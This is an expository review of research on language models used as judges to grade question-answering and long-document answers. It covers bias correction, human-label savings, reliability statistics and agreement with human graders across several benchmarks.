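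In one example in their paper, with $\mathrm{Se} = 0.90$ and $\mathrm{Sp} = 0.70$, about 200 human-graded answers are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. This figure is easy to misread because the reported score in the example is 30%, which corrects to a true accuracy of zero, and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. With the same judge and a true accuracy of 50%, the formula gives about 640 answers.

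Even so, the uncorrected score is no safer. In a simulation with the same two error rates, Lee and colleagues found that ordinary 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values of that accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

### When error rates differ between answering models

PPI requires a separate human-graded sample for each model on the leaderboard, even though human grading is expensive, because the judge's bias can differ between models. In the worked example, the bias is +5 points for a model with a true score of 50% and −3 points for one with a true score of 90%. Subtracting the first model's bias from the second model's reported 87% gives 82% instead of 90%.

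Lee and colleagues favour Rogan-Gladen because it gives the right result for both models as long as $\mathrm{Se}$ and $\mathrm{Sp}$ are the same for both. That assumption is strong, because one model's wrong answers may be off by a century and another's by a day, and a judge will miss more of the smaller errors.

Suppose model A is right 72% of the time and model B 70%. The judge's sensitivity is 0.95 for both, but its specificity is 0.85 for A and 0.70 for B. The reported scores are then 72.6% for A and 75.5% for B, which wrongly ranks B first. Correcting both scores with A's error rates gives 72.0% and 75.6%. B's false lead grows from 2.9 to 3.6 points because the correction divides it by 0.80.

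Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case in real data. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. With Mistral Large as the judge, Youden's $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, mainly because the judge accepted many of Gemma's wrong answers and also rejected right ones.

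| Estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction gives the wrong winner with high apparent confidence. Using separate error rates removes that false confidence, but the resulting interval is too wide to be useful. PPI++ gets the direction right, but its interval still misses the true value.

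These judges were far weaker than the one in the worked example, so a gap this extreme is unlikely for short answers with a clear reference. The mathematics questions in the same study are a better warning for ordinary use. The two models' true scores differed by only 0.3 points, and the difference in $J$ could have been due to chance, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore asks for $\mathrm{Se}$, $\mathrm{Sp}$ and $J$ for each answering model, all with intervals, and treats a small difference in $J$ as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a human-graded sample.

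Another approach, in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and can use different rates for different groups of answers.

Rankings can also reverse for a simpler reason when the judge has no reference answer. Dorner and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions on which the judge's own answer serves as the key. If every model under test correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some others, each additional right answer contradicts the key and lowers the score, so the best model ranks last. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, but when Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of the MMLU benchmark correctly, supplied the key for ten leading models, their order changed considerably.

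### How many human labels a judge can save

If people have to grade a sample for every model anyway, the judge's value lies in making that sample smaller. Dorner and colleagues measure this with a factor $\tau$. At $\tau = 2$, 100 human grades plus the judge are as precise as 200 human grades alone. However many answers the judge grades, the factor cannot exceed

$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad \rho^2 = \frac{(\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)^2\,p(1-p)}{s(1-s)},$$

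where $\rho$ is Pearson's correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Their main theorem says that if percent agreement is at least 50% but no higher than the answering model's accuracy, then $\rho^2$ is at most one half and $\tau$ at most 2. Under those conditions, a judge can save no more than half of the human labels.

A strong model gives few wrong answers. If 5% of its answers are wrong and the judge misgrades 5.5% of all the answers, the judge makes more mistakes than the model does.

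In the worked example, the judge's agreement for the model with 70% accuracy is 92%. This is above the model's accuracy, so the theorem doesn't apply, and $\tau_{\max}$ is 2.9. For the model with 95% accuracy, agreement is 94.5%, just below the model's accuracy, so the theorem applies, and $\tau_{\max}$ is 1.6.

The proof covers yes-or-no verdicts, a human-graded sample drawn uniformly at random, and unbiased estimates that ignore the content of the questions. Scores between 0 and 1 can help a little, but Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for PPI with such scores. In their tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, the gain from yes-or-no verdicts stayed below a factor of two, and in many cases well below it, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

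The condition that the judge's agreement must not exceed the model's accuracy is important for reading comprehension, because comparing a short answer with a reference is usually much easier than answering the question, and Dorner and colleagues exempt such tasks from the limit. For a model that gets 60% of a hard test right, a judge with 95% agreement can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. The limit begins to apply as a model's accuracy approaches the judge's agreement rate, or when the judge has to work out the answer from a long passage without a reference.

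### Reliability coefficients that need no human labels

Some reliability statistics from educational testing need only the judge's verdicts, so they appear to make human grading unnecessary. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tests three of these statistics on answers for which the truth was known.

He made 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and each answer contained a random selection of them, often with a similar sentence in place of a missing claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 then decided for each claim whether the answer contained it. For 180 of the answers, its output had readable verdicts on all ten claims.

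The best known of the three statistics is KR-20, the Kuder-Richardson coefficient. For $K$ checklist items, with $f_i$ as the share of answers credited with item $i$ and $v$ as the variance of the total scores, it is

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i f_i(1-f_i)}{v}\right).$$

KR-20 is high when answers that get credit for one item tend to get credit for the others. The formula doesn't compare verdicts with the truth. KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the true verdicts, which contain no mistakes. A perfect judge would therefore also have scored about 0.52, so that value isn't evidence of a mediocre judge. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, Zhu raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers differ more in quality.

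The other two statistics concern pass marks. With a pass mark of six claims out of ten, the judge's pass-or-fail decisions were correct for 90.0% of the answers. The dependability index, which could be mistaken for an estimate of that percentage, was 0.52 for the judge and 0.54 for the true verdicts. Livingston-Lewis accuracy was slightly higher for the judge (0.76) than for the true verdicts (0.75), even though the true verdicts contain no errors. This statistic estimates whether an answer would pass again with a different sample of claims, so it evaluates the checklist rather than the judge.

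Comparing the verdicts with the truth was much more informative. The judge accepted 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, which gives a sensitivity of 0.999 and a specificity of 0.896. On average, it scored answers almost half a point too high out of ten. It credited one answer about refrigerators with mentioning an expansion valve, although the answer never mentions a valve.

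Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting those lines might remove much of the leniency. The exact error rates are less certain than the argument about KR-20 because they come from one judge and 13 usable questions. The answers also repeated the checklist sentences word for word, which makes grading easier than usual. If every unreadable verdict counts as a mistake, the overall error rate rises from 4.72% to 18.3%.

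## Comparisons with human graders on short answers

Zhu knew whether each answer was correct because he had assembled the answers himself. When real models write the answers, people have to decide which ones are correct. A judge's measured error rates then depend partly on the rules those people follow and partly on which model wrote the answers.

### Long answers from early chat models

Kamalloo and colleagues took 301 questions from NQ-open, a collection of real-world questions with short reference answers, and gathered 1,490 different answers from twelve systems. Two of these were versions of InstructGPT, one given only the question and the other also given 64 sample questions with answers. Two of the researchers graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. They disagreed on 202 answers (13.6%), mostly where the question was ambiguous, asked for a list or had an answer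 that changes over time. A third grader settled the disagreements.

The researchers then gave the same answers to two judge models, InstructGPT itself and GPT-4. The table shows the share of answers that each grader accepted from four of the systems.

| Answering system | People | InstructGPT as judge | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, question only | 71.4% | 77.1% | 68.8% |
| InstructGPT, with 64 samples | 75.8% | 67.8% | 68.8% |
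| FiD-KD (searches for text) | 73.1% | 70.4% | 69.4% |
| DPR (searches for text) | 58.8% | 55.1% | 56.5% |

As judges, InstructGPT and GPT-4 both scored all ten search-based systems 1 to 6 points lower than people did. This pattern did not hold for InstructGPT's own answers. InstructGPT scored the answers it gave from the question alone 9.3 points higher than those it gave after also seeing examples, while people scored them 4.4 points lower. GPT-4 scored the two sets equally.

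The question-only version tended to write long statements with extra details, some of them invented. When asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, it described Jack Nicholson's win at length, although he won in 1976. People rejected 86 of this version's answers, and 47 of those contained claims that the researchers could not trace to any source. Of those 47, InstructGPT accepted 30, BEM (the small trained matcher) accepted 18, and GPT-4 accepted 9.

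These counts set an upper limit on each judge's specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejected, for this system. InstructGPT rejected at most 56 of the 86 wrong answers, or 65%, and GPT-4 at most 77, or 90%. The score InstructGPT gave the system was only 17 answers too high, so it must also have rejected at least 13 right answers. The two kinds of mistake partly cancel out in the score, so the 17-answer difference is less than half the number of mistakes InstructGPT made.

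GPT-4 made a few errors when grading answers in 2023. It rejected "Jermaine Jackson" as the singer of a song with Michael Jackson, although his name was one of the reference answers. Twice it replied "No, the candidate is correct", which a script that checks only the first word would record as a rejection.

Wang and colleagues worked on a larger scale. For EVOUNA they graded answers from five systems to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions, the source of NQ-open, and to 1,938 trivia questions. Their judge was text-davinci-003, the same model that Kamalloo and colleagues call InstructGPT. These are the results on Natural Questions, in percent:

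| Answers from | Human score | Judge's score | Judge's agreement | Second human's agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR + FiD (short answers) | 68.9 | 67.3 | 93.6 | 96.3 | 94 | 92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5 | 58.8 | 84.1 | 96.8 | 83 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 73.0 | 63.0 | 82.2 | 95.6 | 81 | 86 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 78.8 | 66.2 | 80.9 | 96.6 | 80 | 85 |
| Bing Chat | 79.9 | 54.1 | 69.5 | 95.5 | 65 | 88 |

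The last two columns follow from the others. For Bing Chat, the judge disagreed with the human grader on 30.5% of the answers, and its score was 25.8 points too low. It must therefore have wrongly rejected about 28% of all the answers and wrongly accepted about 2%. (The paper prints two conflicting sets of human scores. The table uses the set that is consistent with the paper's other figures.)

Specificity stays between 85% and 92% throughout, while sensitivity falls from 94% to 65%. The judge accepted wrong answers from chat models not much more often than from the older system, but it failed to recognise right answers inside long replies. As a result, it ranked DPR + FiD first and Bing Chat last, whereas Bing Chat came first and DPR + FiD fourth in the human scores.

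Answer length did not cause the same trouble for a second person, who regraded 500 answers from each system, or for a plain substring test like "contains", which agreed with people on 82.3% of Bing Chat's answers. No prompt that Wang and colleagues tried raised the judge's agreement to that level, including one that had it reason before giving a verdict. Four graded examples raised its agreement only to 75.3%, and telling it to ignore background information lowered agreement to 65.7%.

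The same judge model was too lenient with long answers in one study and too strict in the other. Even when grading answers it had written itself without examples to follow, it overrated them by 5.7 points in Kamalloo and colleagues' study and underrated them by 6.7 points in Wang and colleagues' study. At least two differences could explain this. EVOUNA's prompt ties the judge more closely to the reference answers, and its human graders ignored mistakes in the explanation, whereas in the other study an invented detail could make an answer wrong. The data can't separate the effects of these differences, so neither study shows that language models are lenient or strict by nature.

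Human graders agreed with each other much more often in EVOUNA, where they had a reference answer, than in the study where they had only a search engine.

### Trivia answers and the leniency of judges

By 2024 the best judge models agreed with people far more closely. Thakur and colleagues collected answers to 400 trivia questions from nine models, which were GPT-4 Turbo and the base and chat versions of four open models. They then had eleven judge models grade all 3,600 answers. To check human consistency, three people graded the same 1,200 answers. On average, a grader agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time, with a Scott's pi of 0.96, so the researchers used a single grader per answer after that.

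The best judges reached a pi of 0.88, about four points below the agreement between two human graders. The human figure measured against the majority is eight points above the judges', but it is too generous because each grader's own vote counted toward that majority. With three graders and yes-or-no verdicts, 98.5% agreement with the majority means that any two graders agreed on about 97% of the answers, which corresponds to a pi of about 0.92. This is the fairer comparison because the judges were also compared with one person.

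The table gives results for six of the judges. The largest score error is the biggest difference, in percentage points, between the judge's score and the human score for any of the nine answering models.

| Judge model | Scott's pi | Largest score error | Rank correlation | $P_c$ | $P_+$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.88 | 7.5 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 8.25 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
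| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 4.25 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 14.0 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.69 | 18.25 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 18.25 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.87 |

Thakur and colleagues write that the best judges' scores were off by up to 5 points, but the scores they list include the larger errors shown here. For every judge in the table except GPT-4 Turbo, the largest error is on one answering model, Llama 2 13B Chat. Exact match accepted only 0.25% of that model's answers, against 24% and 36% for the smaller and larger versions, so it probably wrapped nearly all of them in extra text, which can lead a judge to misjudge them. Across the other eight models, the largest errors of the two best Llama judges are only 3.5 and 1.75 points.

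Mistral 7B scored every model 5 to 18 points too high, but ranked them as accurately as GPT-4 Turbo did. It inflated the weaker models' scores the most, which narrowed the gaps between scores but mostly preserved their order.

The last two columns of the table come from a simple model of leniency. Suppose a judge applies the grading rule properly with probability $P_c$. The rest of the time it ignores whether the answer is right and accepts it with probability $P_+$. Right answers then get accepted in both ways, and wrong answers only in the second, so

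$$\mathrm{Se} = P_c + (1-P_c)P_+, \qquad 1-\mathrm{Sp} = (1-P_c)P_+.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $P_c = \mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1$, which is Youden's $J$. $P_+$ equals the accuracy Lee and colleagues identified, below which a judge's scores are too high and above which they are too low.

Thakur and colleagues treat values of $P_+$ above 0.5 as a sign of leniency, and most of their judges are above it. But whether a judge's reported scores are too high or too low depends on how $P_+$ compares with the accuracy of the models under test. GPT-4 Turbo's value is 0.69, and human graders gave the nine models an average score of 70%, so the wrong answers it accepts and the right answers it rejects should nearly cancel out. Its scores were 1.2 points too low on average. Llama 2 70B, with a value of 0.99, rejected almost no right answers and overrated all nine models.

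These estimates are rough. JudgeLM, a model trained specifically to judge, has a listed $P_+$ of 0.19. That value would make it very strict, but it gave eight of the nine models higher scores than people did.

The researchers also sorted wrong answers from Llama 2 7B by type and counted how many the two top judges rejected. When an answer named the wrong person or thing, GPT-4 Turbo rejected it 98.3% of the time and Llama 3 70B 96.6%. When an answer was under-specified, the rates were only 33.9% and 23.3%. Their example of an under-specified answer lists the Tudor monarchs as "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", without the numbers needed to identify the last three.

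Much of this may come from a difference in rules. The human graders were told to reject "December" where the reference was "December 20", but the short judge prompt printed in the paper has no rule about detail. Longer prompts that spelled out the rules raised the best judges' agreement only slightly and lowered it for weaker judges. The study doesn't break those results down by error type, so it isn't clear whether the rule about detail fixed this problem. It is also uncertain how much the problem affected scores, because the percentages reported for the error types add up to about 130%. The effect can't have been large for GPT-4 Turbo, which scored Llama 2 7B two points too low overall.

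### Questions about a supplied passage

The graders in the trivia study and in EVOUNA had no passage to check answers against, but Ho and colleagues supplied one. They chose 4,193 questions from Quoref, DROP, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, leaving out yes-or-no questions because string matching handles those well. Eight open models answered the chosen questions, two sizes each from the Mistral, Qwen 2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. The three main judges were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B.

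For the human comparison, the researchers sampled 50 questions from each dataset. Two of the researchers graded the answers. They could see the question, the reference answer and the passage, but not which model had written the answer. They dropped 39 of the 200 questions because the reference answer was wrong. The remaining 161 questions had eight answers each, for a total of 1,288 graded answers.

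The table shows each method's Pearson correlation with the human verdicts, averaged over the answering models.

| Grading method | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 |
| Token F1, pass mark 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Token F1, pass mark 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.85 |

Even the weakest judge did better than F1 with the most favourable pass mark. The paper reports no agreement percentages, but a correlation of 0.85 between two sets of yes-or-no verdicts is high. If Qwen and the human graders had each accepted 75% of the answers, for instance, they would have agreed on about 94% of them. A judge with this correlation could make 100 human grades as informative as about 350 at most, according to the limit that Dorner and colleagues derived.

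The figure for exact match is less reliable. It leaves out Llama 3.1 70B, because none of that model's 161 answers matched the reference exactly, and a correlation is undefined when every score is 0. The model matched exactly on 61.0% of all the Quoref questions and 34.2% of all the DROP questions, so a random sample would have contained dozens of exact matches. The graded questions must have come mainly from those where exact match had failed, at least for this model, although the paper doesn't say so.

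This puts exact match at a disadvantage, because it would do better on a full dataset with many easy matches. It is less of a problem for the judges, since Ho and colleagues recommend using a judge only on answers that fail exact match. The rate of bad references in the sample, 39 out of 200, also can't serve as an estimate for the datasets as a whole. A wrong reference is one reason a strong model's answer fails to match, so wrong references are more common in a sample of failures.

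Qwen's correlation with human graders ranged from 0.72 on Mixtral's answers to 0.95 on Llama 3.1 8B's. In three of the four families, the correlation was lower for the larger model's answers. This may be simply because larger models usually give fewer wrong answers, which by itself lowers both the correlation and kappa, though stronger models' mistakes might also be harder to spot.

The three judges' scores differed greatly for weak models. On Quoref, the Qwen judge gave the oldest answering model, Mistral 7B v0.1, a score of 57.9%, while the Mistral judge gave it 65.6% and the Llama judge 80.5%. Their scores for Llama 3.1 70B were between 89.7% and 93.8%. All three judges ranked Llama 3.1 70B first on Quoref and DROP, but two papers using different judges could report scores for Mistral 7B v0.1 that were more than 20 points apart.

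### Numbers, names and job titles

Ho and colleagues, unusually, break down a judge's agreement by type of answer. Each question contributes eight answers, so dividing the number of answers by eight gives the number of questions each figure is based on.

| Answer type | Questions | Answers | Qwen's correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 | 16 | 1.00 |
| Number | 42 | 336 | 0.90 |
| Name | 58 | 464 | 0.86 |
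| Other text | 20 | 160 | 0.86 |
| Place | 30 | 240 | 0.77 |
| Job title | 9 | 72 | 0.35 |

The success on numerical answers is the most convincing, because the sample is reasonably large and string matching fails badly on them. The perfect score for dates is based on only two questions, so it is very weak evidence.

The figure for job titles is also less reliable than it looks, because it comes from only nine questions. All eight answering models were graded against the same nine reference answers, so a few unclear references could account for most of it. Besides the answers that listed too many or too few professions, the paper prints a question about Michael Nakasone's job at a school in Honolulu. The reference answer is "teaches and conducts", and the answering model replied that he is a band director at Punahou School. The human grader rejected this answer, but Qwen accepted it, as many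 teachers would.

The judge and the human grader can also agree on a doubtful verdict. One question asks who was involved in observing untreated syphilis in African-American men in rural Alabama. The reference answer names John Charles Cutler, a doctor who took part, while the answering model named the U.S. Public Health Service, which ran the study. Both graders marked this wrong. The high correlations mean that the judge follows the reference answer much as a person does, not necessarily that it identifies true answers.

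### Better agreement without the passage

Ho and colleagues reran their three judges with changed prompts. The original prompt had six graded examples and included the passage.

| Judge model | Original | Two examples | No examples | No passage | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

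All three judges agreed with people more often when the prompt left out the passage, and also when it left out the examples. The researchers suspect that comparing two short answers is so simple that additional material only makes it harder. BEM's accuracy had also fallen slightly when its developers added the passage. A judge given the passage may instead start to answer the question itself and give the reference less weight, but the researchers didn't test this.

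However, the sample favours the shorter prompt, because the researchers removed every question with a wrong reference answer before they calculated the correlations. A passage is most useful when the reference is wrong or incomplete, since nothing else in the prompt would reveal the problem. On an uncleaned benchmark, a judge without the passage would reject right answers to questions with wrong references. It would also miss false details that the passage contradicts. The result therefore supports leaving out the passage when the references are reliable and the judge only has to compare short answers with them.

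The paper concludes that changes to the prompt matter little. This fits Qwen, whose correlation stayed between 0.85 and 0.91, but it fits Mistral 7B less well, because Mistral's correlation rose by 0.14 when the examples were removed from its prompt. Without the examples, Mistral agreed with people more closely than Llama 3.3 70B, a model ten times its size, did with the original prompt. Anyone who uses a small model as a judge has good reason to test several prompts on human-graded answers first.

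The same study found little sign that judges favoured their own answers. Only one person graded each answer, so the study could not measure how often two people would have agreed, and some of the judges' apparent errors may be human ones. The researchers did not test closed models, such as those from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, either as judges or to produce answers.

### A wider range of judges

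*Judge's Verdict* fills both of those gaps. Han and colleagues compared 54 judge models, 11 of them closed, with professional graders on 1,994 answers. About a third of the answers are to questions from SQuAD 2.0 and HotpotQA, and the rest concern technical support, conversations, company documents and collections of PDF files. Three people graded every answer as 0, 0.5 or 1, after a trial phase in which they had to reach 80% accuracy.

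The average Cohen's kappa between two people was 0.801. The table shows the average kappa between some of the judges and each of the three people.

| Judge model | Cohen's kappa with people |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.813 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.812 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.811 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.806 |
| *Two people* | *0.801* |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.792 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.785 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.768 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.749 |
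| GPT-4 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 0.720 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.005 |

Han and colleagues call the four judges furthest above the human average, including the top three here, "super-consistent". They ask whether such judges are more reliable than people or miss nuances that people see. The differences hardly support either reading, since Mixtral's lead over the human figure is 0.012 and the paper gives no confidence intervals. A safer conclusion is that the best judges agree with a person about as well as another person does. In EVOUNA, by contrast, the second human agreed with the first much better than the judge did on every chat model's answers.

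Mixtral 8x22B was also one of the four models that wrote the answers, so the top judge was partly grading its own work.

GPT-4, the standard judge of 2023, ranks well below the top, and the chat version of GPT-5 ranks no higher, although it is far more capable than Llama 3 70B at most tasks. Above a certain size, a judge's agreement with people seems to depend more on whether it applies their standard than on its general ability. The scoring method may also have lowered some judges' agreement with people. Each judge graded every answer twice, with the order of the two answers in the prompt reversed, and the final score was the average. Grades of 0.5 and 1 were averaged to 0.75, which no person could give, and the paper doesn't explain how kappa treats such values.

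The human kappa is lower here than in EVOUNA, where it was between 0.86 and 0.92 on Natural Questions. Partial credit gives people more room to disagree, and many of the questions are about business documents. The paper doesn't break its results down by dataset, so it doesn't show how the judges did on SQuAD and HotpotQA alone.

### Judges checked against task success

Researchers can also test a judge without human graders by checking whether its scores predict something that matters in its own right. In *AMA-Bench*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,496 questions about the logs of AI agents, which record each action an agent took and what happened next. The log serves as the passage, and the answering model reads it through a memory system that stores and retrieves parts of it. Qwen 3 32B graded the answers.

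The judge and token F1 ranked the sixteen memory systems very differently. MemoryBank ranked second on F1 (0.293) but only seventh according to the judge, which accepted 34.0% of its answers. A plain search system that retrieves passages with similar meaning ranked fourteenth on F1 (0.152) but fifth according to the judge, which accepted 42.3% of its answers.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether accuracy on such questions predicts useful behaviour by connecting six memory systems to the same agent and having it carry out tasks. In a text adventure game, the agent succeeded 37.5% of the time with the search system and 31.5% with MemoryBank. On database queries the figures were 21.4% and 17.2%. Both results match the judge's ranking of the two systems rather than the ranking by F1. Across all six systems, question-answering accuracy correlated at 0.96 with success in the game and 0.98 with success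 on the queries. With only six systems, one or two very good or very bad ones can produce a high correlation by themselves, but this evidence doesn't depend on any human grader's idea of a correct answer.

### Grading lists item by item

Job titles caused trouble because one verdict had to cover several items. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) avoids this by grading each item separately. Its benchmark has 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items. Models answer mostly from memory, although in one experiment some also received the source page.

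A script splits the answer and the reference into items and pairs them to maximize total word overlap. The judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, then receives one pair at a time and marks it correct or incorrect. Unpaired items count as wrong. The score is an F1 that counts whole items instead of words.

Under this rule, the answer "hip hop artist" would get 1 for precision and 1/3 for recall against "professional wrestler, actor, and hip hop musician", for a score of 0.5. The answer that listed five professions where the reference had only "actor" would get 0.33. A grader limited to yes or no has to mark each of these answers entirely right or entirely wrong.

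People graded 3,313 items from 571 answers by three models. The judge's scores for whole answers correlated at 0.965 with the human scores, and the judge was slightly stricter. The pairing was right for 99.7% of the items. The correlation isn't directly comparable with the 0.85 from Ho and colleagues, because a score for a whole list averages several verdicts, so individual mistakes partly cancel out. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also report that when a judge graded a whole list at once, its verdicts agreed poorly with people's, since a judge tends to accept a list if most of it looks plausible.

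They then used three smaller judges from the Qwen 3.5 family to regrade one model's answers to all 9,045 questions. Even the smallest, with 4 billion parameters, ranked the answers almost as GPT-OSS-120B did, with a rank correlation of 0.972 and an average score difference of 0.022. Once the task is split into single comparisons, little of it seems to require a large model. But they compared the smaller judges' verdicts only with the larger judge's, so any mistakes that all the judges share would not show up.

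## Judges in benchmarks of long documents

*ListQA* could grade answers item by item because its reference answers were lists. A request to explain why a company's revenue fell, or to summarise a medical study, has no such reference list. Two good answers can choose different facts and run to several paragraphs each, so comparing an answer with a single reference doesn't establish whether it is right. A judge can still check an answer's faithfulness, but it has to read the document and look for evidence for every claim, because one unsupported sentence makes the whole answer unfaithful.

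Benchmarks about novels often ask for short answers so that a judge can grade them without the book. Judges agree closely with people on those benchmarks, but much less closely on long answers that the judges have to check against a document.

### Two checks and three judges in FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Google's benchmark of long answers about supplied documents. The benchmark has 1,719 prompts, 860 public and 859 private. Each contains a document from the web, a request, and an instruction to rely only on the document. The documents average 2,500 tokens, or a few pages, and the longest have 32,000. Outside workers wrote the requests, which include question answering, summarising and rewriting. In one, someone asks how window-washing robots work and what they mean for human window washers.

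Judges check whether each response is faithful to the document and, separately, whether it addresses the request. The second check is meant to catch evasive answers such as "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", which is faithful to a report on falling revenue but gives none of the reasons the user wanted. A response that fails either check counts as inaccurate.

The judges were Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For faithfulness, each judge graded every response, and the score was the average of the three pass rates, with no vote on individual responses. The benchmark's other check disqualified a response only if all three judges found major problems with it. These disqualifications lowered the nine tested models' average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points.

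The disqualification rule probably lets many evasive answers through. On 450 responses with human labels, each judge missed between 63% and 81% of one class. The paper doesn't name the class, but it must be the responses that fail to address the request, because far more responses would have lost their points if the judges had missed that many of those that do address it. The rule also requires all three judges to agree, so it catches even fewer evasive answers than a single judge would.

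### Checking sentence by sentence

Jacovi and colleagues tested each judge with seven faithfulness prompts on about 400 human-labelled responses. The table compares a prompt for a single verdict on the whole response with the prompt they chose for each judge.

| Judge model | Unfaithful responses accepted, one verdict | Unfaithful responses accepted, chosen prompt | Faithful responses rejected, one verdict | Faithful responses rejected, chosen prompt |
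|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% | 45% | 7% | 11% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95% | 56% | 4% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 32% | 1% | 17% |

When asked for a single verdict on the whole response, GPT-4o and Gemini accepted nearly everything. All three chosen prompts require the judge to label each sentence separately, and Gemini and GPT-4o must also quote an excerpt from the document for each sentence they label as supported. With these prompts, the judges caught many more unfaithful responses, but they still accepted between a third and just over half of all unfaithful responses. When the researchers had GPT-4o check each sentence a second time, it accepted only 18% of the unfaithful responses but rejected 39% of the faithful ones.

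Differences in strictness between judges greatly affect scores. On the private prompts, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 75.1% with Gemini as the judge, 64.6% with Claude and 51.3% with GPT-4o, although all three graded the same responses. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which judge gave it.

The benchmark uses judges from three companies because models tend to favour their own answers. Jacovi and colleagues found that the judges rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average than those of other models, but the paper doesn't explain how this figure was calculated. In the detailed scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked its own responses first on the public prompts, where the other two judges ranked them fourth, but all three judges ranked them fourth on the private prompts. Google's lead doesn't depend on its own judge, because GPT-4o also put Gemini 1.5 Flash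 and Gemini 2.0 Flash in the first two places on both sets.

### Why version 2 changed the judges

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) kept the prompts given to the answering models but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revised the judge prompt. It based the change on a new private test set of 320 responses with human labels.

The judges were chosen by macro-F1, which averages the F1 for faithful responses and the F1 for unfaithful ones, so the rarer class counts as much as the common one. F1 here counts whole responses instead of words. The counts in the table were calculated from the paper's percentages, and the last row shows what a judge would get by accepting every response.

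| Judge model and prompt | Macro-F1 | Percent agreement | Faithful responses accepted (of 252) | Unfaithful responses rejected (of 68) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 65.3 | 75.9% | 210 | 33 |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 65.2 | 71.6% | 183 | 46 |
| GPT-5, old prompt | 61.8 | 79.1% | 234 | 19 |
| GPT-4o, old prompt | 59.7 | 75.9% | 223 | 20 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 56.9 | 80.9% | 249 | 10 |
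| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, old prompt | 53.2 | 67.8% | 198 | 19 |
| *Accept everything* | 44.1 | 78.8% | 252 | 0 |

The old judges caught at most 20 of the 68 unfaithful responses, which is a good reason to replace them. Choosing a judge by percent agreement would have been a mistake, because Gemini 1.5 Pro has the highest agreement in the table but caught only 10 of the unfaithful responses. Both new judges agree with people less often than a judge that accepted every response would.

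For GPT-5, much of the improvement came from the prompt. With the new wording, GPT-5 caught 46 unfaithful responses instead of 19, but it also rejected 69 faithful responses instead of 18.

A single verdict from either new judge is weak evidence. People agreed with 33 of the 75 "unfaithful" verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash (44%) and 46 of the 115 from GPT-5 (40%). The judges' "faithful" verdicts were correct 86% and 89% of the time, respectively, but 79% of all the responses were faithful. Cohen's kappa comes to 0.31 for Gemini and 0.32 for GPT-5, compared with about 0.81 for the best judges in *Judge's Verdict*.

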